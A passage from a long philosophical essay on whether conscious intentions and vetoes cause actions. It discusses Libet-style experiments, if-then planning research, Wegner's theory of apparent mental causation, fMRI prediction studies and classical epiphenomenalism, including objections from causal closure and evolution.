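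The guest might still be responsible for the drumming in some other way, perhaps because the host has complained about it before. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) sets out Levy's later view that moral responsibility requires consciousness of some of the facts that give an action its moral significance. On this view, the guest's responsibility depends on whether they know they are disturbing the speech. If they hear themselves drumming and carry on, they can be responsible even though they never noticed an urge. Levy can therefore reject the demand that people consciously start their decisions and still think consciousness matters to responsibility.

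Libet's students fall somewhere between the two cases. They noticed the urge, but by Libet's estimate they had only about 100 ms to stop it. A person who doesn't stop an urge in that time has hardly considered it. Consent is more plausible if the person had already decided to act on such urges, as the students had when they agreed to take part.

### Three conditions for control

The cases so far suggest three conditions that a veto should meet to count as control:

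1. The outcome matches the decision: the person decides to stop, and the movement stops.
2. The outcome depends on the decision: if the person had decided to go ahead, the movement would have happened.
3. The decision answers to reasons: the person would have decided differently in at least some situations that gave them good reason to.

Suppose the email writer decides not to click, and at that instant a cramp locks their finger. The outcome matches the decision but doesn't depend on it, because the finger would have stopped anyway. Another writer might be so afraid of the boss that they wouldn't send even an email warning of a fire. This writer's veto meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The veto of an ordinary writer, who would have sent the warning, meets all three.

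Frankfurt's later work raises a problem for the second condition. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan describes a case in which someone has a dormant addiction without knowing it. This person takes the drug for their own reasons, but if they had not, the addiction would have made them take it. They would have taken the drug whatever they decided, yet they seem to have acted freely. One way to repair the condition is to set aside back-up causes that played no part in what happened. Without the addiction, the person's decision would have determined whether they took the drug. In the same way, a writer who stops their own finger controls it even if a cramp would have stopped it a moment later.

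A veto with unconscious causes can meet all three conditions. Removing those causes wouldn't help it meet any of them, and would make the third harder to meet, because a decision that nothing influences isn't influenced by reasons either. A veto that earlier events influenced but didn't determine could also meet all three, so the conditions don't favour determinism. Incompatibilists will still object that the conditions are too weak. If the past determined that the writer would hold back, the writer could not have decided otherwise, and incompatibilists don't think it is enough that the finger would have moved if they had. Compatibilists think control requires no further alternative.

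Libet's evidence looks incomplete by this standard. The urges his students reported suppressing may have been fading anyway, so the second condition is in doubt. The third hardly applies to a choice between equally good moments to act.

None of the three conditions requires awareness, so the writer could meet them all and learn of the veto only afterwards. For conscious control, the outcome would also have to depend on the writer's conscious state.

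### Intentions to act now and plans made earlier

Libet timed people's awareness of an urge to move right away. Philosophers call an intention to act now "proximal" and an intention to act later "distal". Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, gives the example of someone who has long intended to go to Paris but decides to go and buys a ticket only when an opportunity comes up. People can form distal intentions after lengthy conscious reasoning. The students in Libet-type studies had no use for such reasoning when they moved because, as Mele points out in Big Questions Online's *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate*, the timing didn't matter. But they had agreed beforehand to flex their wrists during the session, and a readiness potential that starts half a second before each movement can't show that this earlier decision had no effect.

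Psychologists have studied in detail one kind of distal intention, the implementation intention, or if-then plan, which links a situation to a response, as in "If I enter the cafeteria, then I will buy an apple." Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues describe this as conscious thought leading to automatic action later, with no need for another conscious intention when the situation arises. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, report that laboratory experiments suggest the plan makes the situation easier to notice and creates a strong link in memory between the situation and the response.

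Some of these plans are for stopping an action. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the example of a person who plans to put their phone back in their bag whenever they catch themselves reaching for it in a meeting. This person doesn't have to work out reasons for stopping in the last 100 ms before acting, because they have already done so.

Melum and Martiny-Huenger's *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, published in April 2026, is the newest meta-analysis and covers 12 randomised comparisons with 2,399 adults. The control groups were encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables but got no help with if-then plans. People who made the plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48), or about 23 grams. The main weakness is that every study relied on self-reported eating, and people who had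 made a plan may have been keener to report success.

Broader meta-analyses usually report a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Hedges' *g* is nearly the same. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) reported an average *d* of 0.65. The Behavioral Scientist reports that a much larger 2024 analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found smaller effects.

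| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006 | 94 tests | *d* = 0.65 |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 2024, all outcomes | 642 tests | *d* = 0.36 |
| The same, behaviour only | part of the 642 tests | *d* = 0.27 |
| The same, all outcomes, Bayesian correction for bias | 642 tests | *d* = 0.15 |
| Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026, children | 52 effects from 42 studies | *g* = 0.31 (0.18 without outliers) |

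If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.27 means the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one, or 56% if the effect is 0.15. The effect is probably real but small, and it varies a good deal between studies.

Two field trials measured behavior without relying on self-report. In a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, Sheeran and Orbell asked one group to specify when, where and how they would book a cervical screening appointment. Medical records showed that 92% of them attended, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already highly motivated. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats about their plans for voting. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those assigned no call. Because the comparison group was assigned no call, these figures alone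 can't separate the effect of planning from that of being reminded.

Judged by the three conditions, if-then plans have a drawback. Breitwieser and Reinelt note that people have less control over planned responses when carrying them out. Someone might automatically put the phone back in the bag just when they had good reason to answer it. Planning gives people more control over what they will do later, but it can make them less responsive to reasons when the time comes.

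### Duties to act

Many duties require people to act, and a power to veto seems of little use for these. A parent who hears the baby crying and wants to stay in bed will not fulfil their duty by holding back. Libet cited the Ten Commandments in his favour, but even they include the command to honour one's father and mother, which nobody can obey just by refraining from actions.

Velmans points out that someone may strongly wish not to do something and decide to do it anyway. He calls this a veto too, one that activates muscles instead of inhibiting them. But a parent who gets up out of duty, despite not wanting to, isn't exercising a veto in the sense used here, because they haven't begun to prepare a movement that they then stop. Libet would have to say either that the parent's conscious will starts the action, which he thought unlikely, or that the parent must wait for an unconscious urge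 to get up and then not veto it. On the second answer, the parent can do their duty only if a suitable urge arises.

The three conditions apply to starting an action as well as to stopping one. The parent controls getting up if they get up because they decided to, would have stayed in bed if they had decided to, and would have decided differently if they had heard that their partner was already with the baby. They can also plan for it the evening before: "If the baby cries, then I will get up." This meets the objection, but only by giving up Libet's idea that the veto is the special way people control what they do.

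### Is it the conscious part of the plan that works?

The parent's plan might change what they do even if their awareness of the plan has no effect. In *From conscious thought to automatic action*, Martiny-Huenger (2017) asks whether conscious thoughts such as intentions help to cause actions or are only by-products of unconscious processes.

The planning experiments were not designed to test whether awareness of a plan affects behaviour. Researchers ask only some people to make an if-then plan, so the groups differ in whether they have a plan, not in whether they are aware of a plan that both have. Giving the control group the same encouragement helps rule out encouragement alone as the cause of the difference, but it doesn't separate awareness of the plan from the brain processes that store the link between situation and response. Those processes might be a common cause of both the change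 in behaviour and the experience of planning.

A better test would compare people who knowingly made a plan with people who acquired the same link without being aware of it. This would be difficult because forming a plan normally requires understanding its words and thinking about the situation. If the first group did better, that would be evidence that access consciousness helps, but it would not show that the experience of planning had an effect of its own. Someone who accepts the exclusion argument, on which a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for the experience, would attribute the whole difference to the brain activity that accompanies awareness.

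## The case that conscious intentions are by-products

The planning experiments leave open whether awareness of a plan has any effect on behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that even the intention people are aware of just before they act does not cause their action. His case for local epiphenomenalism is the strongest because it also explains why people are so sure that their conscious intentions cause their actions.

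### How people infer that they acted

David Hume pointed out that when one billiard ball hits another, people see only one movement follow the other and infer that the first caused the second. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley argue that people learn about their own agency in the same way. In their example, someone in a park on a windless day thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then it does. If this happened again, the person would start to feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think people feel that they move their own arms for much the same reason, because the thought of moving comes before the movement.

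On their theory, someone feels that they willed an action when three conditions hold:

1. The thought of the action comes shortly before it (priority). Wegner and Wheatley guess that the longest workable gap is somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds.
2. The thought fits the action (consistency).
3. The person notices no other likely cause (exclusivity).

Someone might think of tipping a bowl of soup over their boss's head, forget about it, and then do it days later at a dinner party. Wegner and Wheatley expect the act wouldn't feel willed, because the thought came too long before it.

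None of the conditions requires the thought to cause the action. In Wegner and Wheatley's model, one unconscious process produces the thought and another produces the action, and the two may or may not be connected. The person is aware of the thought and then of the action, so the thought seems to be the cause. Nahmias calls this arrangement "modular epiphenomenalism".

Wegner and Wheatley also make a bolder claim, that "the real causes of human action are unconscious". This doesn't follow from their account of the feeling of willing. People could infer that their thoughts cause their actions and be right, and Wegner and Wheatley accept that the apparent and real causes probably match some of the time. Experiments on the feeling therefore can't establish the bolder claim by themselves.

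### The "I Spy" experiment

To test the theory, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel that they had intended something another person did. Each of 51 undergraduates sat opposite someone who seemed to be another student but was working for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

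The student also heard words over headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On four trials the accomplice followed secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials the accomplice let the student make the stop.

Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52. As the priority condition predicts, scores were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The effect was only modestly statistically significant (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p < .05).

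The scores are less impressive when compared with those for the free stops, which averaged only 56. A score near the middle of the line doesn't suggest much confidence in having acted. The students kept their fingers on the board throughout and knew their partner was moving it too, so a middling score may have been a sensible answer about a joint action. A lot of data was also missing, mainly because the accomplice couldn't always force the stop. Each time interval had only 27 to 40 usable scores, and only eight students had usable scores for all four intervals.

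Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a word made students steer towards the toy it named. On free stops, the cursor ended an average of 7.60 cm from a toy the student had just heard named. When the word referred to something not in the picture, the average distance from the toys was 7.83 cm, which was not significantly different. But students said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the toy. A student who was looking for a swan when the cursor landed on it might call the stop intended because they had found what they were looking for.

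The experiment is reasonable evidence that a well-timed thought can increase people's sense of having intended something. It did not test whether the students' intentions moved the cursor when they were free to stop it themselves.

### Acting without the feeling of acting

People also make the opposite mistake. Wegner and Wheatley describe a patient with alien hand syndrome whose left hand grabbed nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat in her sleep, so she slept with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted by itself. In "utilization behaviour", which can follow frontal lobe damage, patients use objects simply because someone presents them. Mele repeats Wegner's example of a patient who was given three pairs of glasses and put on all three.

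Some people with schizophrenia hear their own thoughts as another person's voice. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that this happens when a thought clashes with what the person was about to think, as when "Eat the wax fruit" comes to mind during a conversation about the weather. They explain hypnosis by a lack of exclusivity. When a hypnotist suggests that someone's arm is rising and it rises, the person credits the hypnotist's words rather than their own thoughts.

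Healthy people can lose track of their own agency without hypnosis. In "facilitated communication", helpers held the hands of people with autism or cerebral palsy at a keyboard, and many sincerely believed they were only steadying the hands. Researchers found that the helpers were producing the messages. In a similar laboratory study by Wegner and Fuller, students had to answer easy yes-or-no questions by sensing a partner's tiny finger movements. The students thought the partner could hear the questions, but the partner heard nothing. They still answered 87% of the questions correctly and gave the partner 37% of the credit.

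These cases make it hard to argue that people directly perceive their own willing, but they are weaker evidence that conscious thoughts have no effect. Wegner and Wheatley themselves write that the students did not realise "that their thoughts are the cause of these answers". By that description, a student's thought that Washington is the capital of the United States led to the correct key press, and only the feeling of having willed it was missing.

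Brasil-Neto and colleagues used magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to influence which index finger people moved. The people still felt they were choosing freely. However, Wegner and Wheatley point out that the researchers did not report in detail how they assessed this feeling. The result also shows only that people can be unaware of one of the several influences a choice can have.

### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

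Wegner also relied on Libet's finding that the readiness potential begins before people report an urge to move. The gap was only a fraction of a second, so critics could attribute it to errors in people's reports. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) looked for much earlier activity that predicted which of two actions a person would choose.

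The analysis covered 12 people scanned with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each person watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it immediately. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average, they pressed 21.6 seconds into a trial, and in about nine trials out of ten they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

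The team trained a computer program to tell apart the patterns of activity that preceded left and right presses. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one towards the back, carried information about the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen changes lag behind neural activity, so the neural activity may have occurred up to 10 seconds before the reported decision. That gap is too long to be explained by people misjudging when they decided.

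The predictions were not very accurate. Guessing would be right half the time. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, puts their accuracy at about 60%, and the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives 55 to 60%. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached 57% at most.

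A choice between two equally likely buttons contains one bit of information. If the program is right 60% of the time, and equally often for left and right, its prediction supplies:

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

Predictions from brain scans leave about 97% of the uncertainty about a person's choice. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) did as well without a scanner, by predicting people's choices from their earlier responses. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier responses also predict choices in the group's own fMRI studies.

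| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Brain activity, Soon and colleagues, 2008 | about 60% |
| Brain activity, Bode and colleagues, 2011 | up to 57% |
| The person's previous choice | 62–64% |

This raised the suspicion that the scanner had picked up leftover activity from the previous choice. If so, the same activity should reveal the previous choice better than the next one. Soon and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't reveal the previous choice at all, which is good evidence against this explanation. The comparison still matters because a fact can help predict a choice without being a decision. For example, having pressed the left button 20 seconds ago isn't a decision about what to press next.

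Mele thinks the scanner more likely detected a slight unconscious bias towards one button than a decision to press it. A person with such a bias could still decide either way. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* makes the same point. But a noisy scanner might read even a firm decision poorly. In a control experiment by Soon and colleagues, people chose a hand on cue and then waited for a second cue before responding. Even during the wait, after they had chosen, the program could identify the hand from activity in a motor planning area only 67% of the time. An accuracy of 60% could therefore reflect either a weak bias or a decision that the scanner barely detects.

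Jeay Bizot (2023) provides some evidence that people have not yet made their choice when preparatory brain activity begins. Scalp recordings showed this activity a second or more before spontaneous button presses, but a computer analysis could not predict what people would choose until just before they moved. This fits the idea that people get ready to press before settling on a button, although scalp recordings might miss information that fMRI can detect.

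Predictions can be more accurate over shorter periods. Mele reports that Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman used electrodes inside the brain to predict people's decisions to move with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the moment people said they became aware of them. But Mele points out that the researchers may have predicted when people would report an urge, rather than detected a decision already made.

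### Movement guided without conscious vision

The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale reached a related conclusion from research on vision. A woman known as DF could not recognise objects by their shape after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain in 1988. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues showed her a slot set at different angles. She did very badly when asked to turn a card to match the slot's angle, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand moved forward. She also opened her fingers to suit the width of a block when picking it up, but could not show its width with her finger and thumb.

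Patients with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe, tend to have the reverse problem. They can describe an object's position or angle but reach for it inaccurately. Milner and Goodale proposed that one visual pathway, to the temporal lobe, supports conscious perception, and another, to the parietal lobe, guides movements as people make them.

If this is right, people are mistaken when they think that the shape they consciously see guides their fingers. Light reaching the eye would cause both the conscious view of the object and the movement of the hand, but through separate processing. Researchers still dispute how complete the separation is. Thomas Schenk, for example, found that DF no longer adjusted her grip properly when she could not feel the object at the end of the reach, which suggests that touch had been helping her.

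Even a complete separation between the visual pathways for perception and action would not show that conscious intentions are by-products. DF understood the request to post the card and meant to do it. Milner and Goodale give the perceptual pathway a part in identifying objects and choosing what to do with them. Their evidence concerns how the hand carries out an intention, so it does not address a veto, which is a decision about whether to carry out the intention at all.

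### What this makes of a veto

Wegner and Wheatley also apply their theory to self-control, suggesting that the feeling of will may be particularly strong when the thought of stopping seems to have overridden a pressing impulse. Suppose the email writer thinks "don't" and the finger stops. The thought came just before the stop and fits it, and the writer's anger can't explain the stop, since it pushed towards sending. All three conditions hold, so the writer feels a surge of self-control, regardless of what stopped the finger.

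On this view, the feeling of having held back an action, like the feeling of having intended one, reflects a process that has already happened. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner describes such experiences as the mind's way of estimating its own authorship. These estimates seem especially prone to error in the case of vetoes. Someone who thinks "left" and then moves their right hand can see the mismatch, but if they think "don't" and stay still, the stillness matches the thought even if the urge had already faded.

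The feeling of holding back is therefore poor evidence for a conscious veto, though the conscious thought "don't" may still have played a part in stopping the finger. The fMRI predictions don't rule out that people have a chance to stop, either. In a press release carried by the science news service idw, the researchers warned that their results did not finally rule out free will, and that they still had to investigate whether a decision prepared in this way "can still be reversed".

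### Does the evidence show that intentions are idle?

In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele takes Wegner to defend scientific epiphenomenalism, the view that neither conscious intentions nor their physical correlates cause actions. Experiments can test only the claim about the correlates, and Mele argues that the data don't support it.

One argument for Wegner's conclusion is that unconscious brain events precede conscious intentions. Roediger, Goode and Zaromb, whom Mele quotes, wrote that a conscious intention clearly cannot cause an action if a neural event precedes the intention and correlates with the action. Mele compares this to saying that a burning fuse can't set off a firecracker because someone lit the fuse first. As with Libet's results, the earlier brain event may cause the action by causing the intention.

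Wegner also argues from cases in which people are wrong about their own agency. He writes that "it has to be one way or the other": either automatic actions are oddities in a life run by conscious intentions, or unconscious processes are the basic system and the feeling of will is an add-on. Mele sees no reason to accept this choice, since conscious intentions and automatic processes may work together. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie objects that the experience of willing can sometimes be wrong without always being wrong, just as people who remember locking the front door are sometimes mistaken but usually did lock it.

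These replies are convincing, but Wegner still has a good point. If the feeling of will comes from the same inference whether or not an intention caused the action, people can't tell from the feeling whether it did. Anyone who thinks that conscious intentions cause actions needs other evidence.

Mele suggests a Libet-style experiment in which people have to decide consciously when to flex and then flex in response. If they can do this, the conscious decision or its correlate seems to be as much a cause of the movement as a starting signal is in a reaction-time test. Wegner's supporters might reply that people would have flexed even if the decision had been unconscious. Mele answers, rightly, that a cause is still a cause even if a back-up would have had the same effect. But we can't simply assume that people in the experiment flex because of their conscious decisions, since Wegner denies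 this.

Mele's better evidence comes from plans. In a study by Orbell and colleagues, all of the women who wrote down when and where they would examine their breasts in the next month reported doing so, compared with 53% of equally motivated women who weren't asked to plan. Mele notes that the 14 planners reported doing it at the time and place they had specified, and thinks it would be "beyond amazing" if they had done this without ever being conscious of their plans. The group was small, the results were self-reported, and the study didn't compare conscious with unconscious plans. Still, the researchers found that memory for the time and place helped to explain the effect, and being aware of a plan plausibly helps people remember it. The study therefore counts against the claim that the correlates of conscious intentions never affect behaviour.

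Wegner also thinks the feeling of will is useful. He compares it to a ship's compass, which doesn't steer the ship but informs the person who does. As Mele points out, informing someone is an effect. If a writer's sense of having held back a message leads them to tell a friend "I nearly sent it", that sense has helped to cause speech, which is a physical event. Wegner is therefore not a classical epiphenomenalist, although he uses the word "epiphenomenon".

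### Which local claims survive

The evidence supports a modest version of Wegner's account of the feeling of will, in which people rely at least partly on inference to tell what they have done. They can wrongly infer that they did something or that they did not. Milner and Goodale's claim that conscious vision does not guide the details of a grasp also has good support, though conscious vision and the visual control of action may not be completely separate.

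Unconscious processes probably also influence some choices before people are aware of choosing. Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues (2022) review a growing literature on such influences and acknowledge its methodological limitations. But an influence can make a choice more likely without determining it, and a slight bias probably matters more when the options are equally good, as the buttons were.

Research has not established that conscious intentions never cause the actions they are about. Wegner's evidence concerns intentions to act immediately and has little bearing on plans people have thought through.

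A narrower, local epiphenomenalism may be true of simple movements. Mele suggests asking a friend to flex a wrist several times during a conversation, and then asking how often they were aware of intending to flex right then. It would not be surprising if they said never. The awareness that Libet's students reported may have come largely from being told to watch for it, and unconscious intentions might have moved their wrists just as well. But Mele notes that some students may have treated the conscious urge as a signal to flex. For them the urge, or its correlate, would have been one of the causes of the movement, so local epiphenomenalism could be true of some students and false of others.

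## Classical epiphenomenalism and the objections to it

Mele allows that either the conscious urge or its neural correlate may have moved some students' wrists. Classical epiphenomenalists think the cause is always the neural correlate, whether the experience is an urge to move, a decision to stop or a toothache. Their view also covers experiences that come well before an action, so they don't have to show that the experience comes too late or that people misjudge their own agency.

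The name comes from medicine, where doctors in the late nineteenth century called a symptom an epiphenomenon if it accompanied a disease without contributing to it. The philosophical idea is older. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* cites an early version in a 1755 book by the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet, who considered the hypothesis that the soul is "a mere spectator of the movements of its body".

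### Huxley's frog and steam whistle

The most famous defence of the view is a lecture by the British biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley describes a frog that has lost the front part of its brain, which he took to be the organ of consciousness. The frog can live for months, but it sits still and will starve rather than feed itself. But if someone holds it on their palm and slowly turns the hand over, the frog climbs carefully over the edge onto the back of the hand. If someone irritates its skin while a book stands between it and the light, it jumps and avoids the book. Huxley concluded that machinery able to do so much without consciousness "might well do all".

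Huxley's human example was a French sergeant with a head wound. For 15 to 30 hours at a time, the sergeant showed no reaction to pins or strong electric shocks, yet he ate, smoked and dressed himself. He had once sung in a café. During one episode his doctor put a roll of paper in his hand, and when sunlight from a window fell on him, he sang three songs as if on stage. He then drank a tumbler of strong vinegar without a grimace. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious.

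Descartes argued that animals are machines without experiences. Huxley agreed that they are machines but thought they probably do have experiences, since human consciousness was unlikely to have appeared without simpler forms before it. He compared an animal's consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. He thought the same was true of people, and concluded that "the feeling we call volition is not the cause of a voluntary act". He called the feeling a symbol of the brain state that does cause the act.

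Huxley still believed in a kind of free will. A greyhound chasing a hare is free because it is doing what it wants, and it is not free while someone holds it on a leash. This compatibilist account would also cover a greyhound that holds itself back. The dog's brain would restrain it, and any feeling of restraint would be a by-product.

The frog is weak evidence for epiphenomenalism. It shows at most that an animal can climb and jump without consciousness, and consciousness might still affect behavior in animals that have it. The damaged frog also no longer did anything unprompted. It had lost both brain tissue and any experiences that the tissue produced, so Huxley couldn't tell which loss caused this. Later epiphenomenalists have relied more on a general argument about physical causes.

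### The argument from causal closure

The argument has three premises:

1. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure).
2. Experiences are not physical events (dualism).
3. Physical events that have a sufficient physical cause do not routinely have a separate, non-physical cause as well (no routine double causation).

Suppose a physical cause was sufficient to stop the email writer's finger. If the experience of deciding to stop is not physical, it could only have been an extra cause, and the third premise rules out such extra causes as a regular feature of human action. So the experience did not stop the finger. The full epiphenomenalist view adds that brain events cause experiences, which is plausible given the effects of brain damage.

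The argument covers only events that have a sufficient cause. If some brain events are partly random, experiences might still influence how they turn out. Epiphenomenalists therefore need the somewhat stronger principle that nothing non-physical affects even the probabilities of physical events.

Double causation, where an event has two sufficient causes, does happen. *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (Strøm-Hansen, 2021) gives the example of someone getting wet by swimming in the sea while it rains. But it would be strange if every voluntary movement had two sufficient causes. Double causation also wouldn't give opponents of epiphenomenalism an experience that makes a difference. The swimmer would be just as wet without the rain, and if the finger would have stopped without the experience, then the experience made no difference. Nor could anyone find evidence for the extra cause, since the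 physical cause would already explain whatever they observed.

The argument supports epiphenomenalism only if dualism is true. If the writer's decision is a brain event, it can be the physical cause that closure requires. (The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument tries to raise a similar problem for physicalists who distinguish mental properties from physical ones.) Epiphenomenalists therefore need a separate reason to think that experiences aren't physical.

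The best-known reason comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the painfulness of pain. Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a colourless room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that this information must be non-physical, since she already had all the physical information. He combined this with closure and concluded that qualia have no physical effects.

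Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that in our world one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. The philosopher David Lewis had also used the connection with epiphenomenalism against Jackson's original position, arguing that anyone who believes in special, non-physical information about experience has to treat it as having no physical effects. He took that as a reason not to believe in it.

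William Robinson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism, is one of the few philosophers who still defend the view at length. One of his reasons for separating experiences from brain events is that we cannot see why any pattern of nerve activity should have to come with pain, an itch, or any feeling at all. He accepts that this doesn't prove there is no necessary connection. He also draws on the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's observation that even a simple sensation requires very complicated nerve processes. Behaviour requires complicated nerve processes too, so it seems more economical to suppose that the first processes lead directly to the second than that a simple sensation comes between them and produces the complexity again.

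Few people find epiphenomenalism attractive for its own sake. Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, quotes Anthony Rudd's description of it as "characteristically a theory of last resort", one that people accept because the alternatives seem even less plausible.

### One brain process with two effects

On the epiphenomenalist account of a veto, one process in the email writer's brain both cancels the finger's movement and produces the experience of holding back. This is a common-cause structure, but unlike in Wegner's model, the process underlying the conscious decision does stop the finger. The experience may come before the finger stops, so the account could be true even if Libet was right that people have 100 ms to veto a movement.

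The writer might object, "But if I hadn't had that experience, I would have sent the email," and epiphenomenalists can agree. If the stopping process always produces the experience and nothing else does, then without the experience there would have been no stopping process, and nothing would have stopped the finger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a barometer. It may be true that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but only because falling air pressure causes both.

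The writer's sentence can also mean that the finger would not have stopped without the experience, even if the writer's brain had been exactly as it was. Epiphenomenalists deny this. They think the stopping process would have stopped the finger anyway. We could test the equivalent claim about a barometer by jamming the needle and seeing whether the storm still comes. Nobody can remove an experience while leaving the brain process unchanged, because on the epiphenomenalist view a law of nature ties the two together.

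A movement can depend on a person's conscious state, in the sense that if one had been different the other would have been too, even if the experience plays no part in stopping the movement. This matters for what counts as conscious control.

### Is the view obviously absurd?

Most people's first objection is that feelings obviously affect what we do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if wanting something never literally causes anyone to reach for it, then "practically everything I believe about anything is false" and it is the end of the world.

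Epiphenomenalists reply that causation is never obvious. In a cartoon, one character seems to knock another over, though both are only drawings. A moving car casts a series of shadows, and no shadow causes the next. We notice that movements regularly follow decisions, but we would notice the same thing if a common cause produced both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, life would feel no different if epiphenomenalism were true. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to observe their experiences causing their actions. But it doesn't show that the ordinary belief in such causation is mistaken, and it is reasonable to want a strong argument before giving up a belief so central to how we understand ourselves.

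Some critics worry that epiphenomenalism would leave us with no control over our actions. Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, answers that this depends on which mental states have no effects. Someone who denies effects only to qualia can still say that beliefs, desires and intentions cause actions. The email writer would hold back because they wanted to keep their job and believed they would lose it if they sent the message. Only the felt quality of their worry would have no effect. Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, thinks the objection does succeed against the stronger view that no mental state causes anything.

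The milder view preserves much of what people want from self-control. But on this view, qualia can't influence the beliefs that guide behaviour. If the pain of a burn caused the belief "I'm in pain", and that belief caused a cry for help, the pain would have caused the cry after all. Jackson allowed qualia to affect other mental states, so he would have had to say that those states have no physical effects either.

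### Natural selection

Consciousness presumably evolved. Natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects survival or reproduction, so it seems that consciousness must have physical effects.

Jackson replied that some traits evolve as by-products. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a warm coat has to be heavy, and the warmth helps the bear more than the weight hinders it. In the same way, selection may have favoured certain brain processes that happen to produce experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we understand why a warm coat has to be heavy, but not why a useful brain process has to come with a feeling. We want an explanation, just as we would if a company said it ignored religion when hiring but all its employees turned out to share one.

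Epiphenomenalists can offer only a law of nature linking the brain process to the feeling. This explains little, but it answers the objection as stated, because an evolved trait need not have been useful itself and dualists of every kind need laws like this.

Recent work on the evolution of consciousness mostly assumes that it has a function. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, discuss philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like us but have no experiences. They argue that if the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where an injury happened, a being without it would not learn to do so, and therefore would not behave exactly like us. They acknowledge that this could be seen as begging the question, since epiphenomenalists deny that the painfulness is necessary. *Towards a neuroethological approach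 to consciousness* also explicitly adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness has a function.

Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, argues that consciousness must have effects if evolution is to explain it. But he accepts that, for any proposed function, an unconscious mechanism could conceivably produce the same behaviour using the same amount of energy. He finds this hard to rule out for simple sensations but thinks vision may be different. On his model, small groups of neurons each produce a part of the visual scene, and their physical positions affect what the animal sees. This would allow the animal to control its gaze in a way that has no unconscious equivalent. The proposal is speculative, and an epiphenomenalist would attribute the better control to the neurons alone.

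De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, explain why evolutionary reasoning has trouble establishing more. One theory they criticize is Walter Veit's, which concerns the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals some 540 to 520 million years ago. As animals became able to do more things, they had to weigh very different options, such as feeding and escaping, against one another. Veit thinks pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as a common currency for these choices. De Weerd and Dung reply that this shows at most that animals needed some way to value their options, which might have been unconscious.

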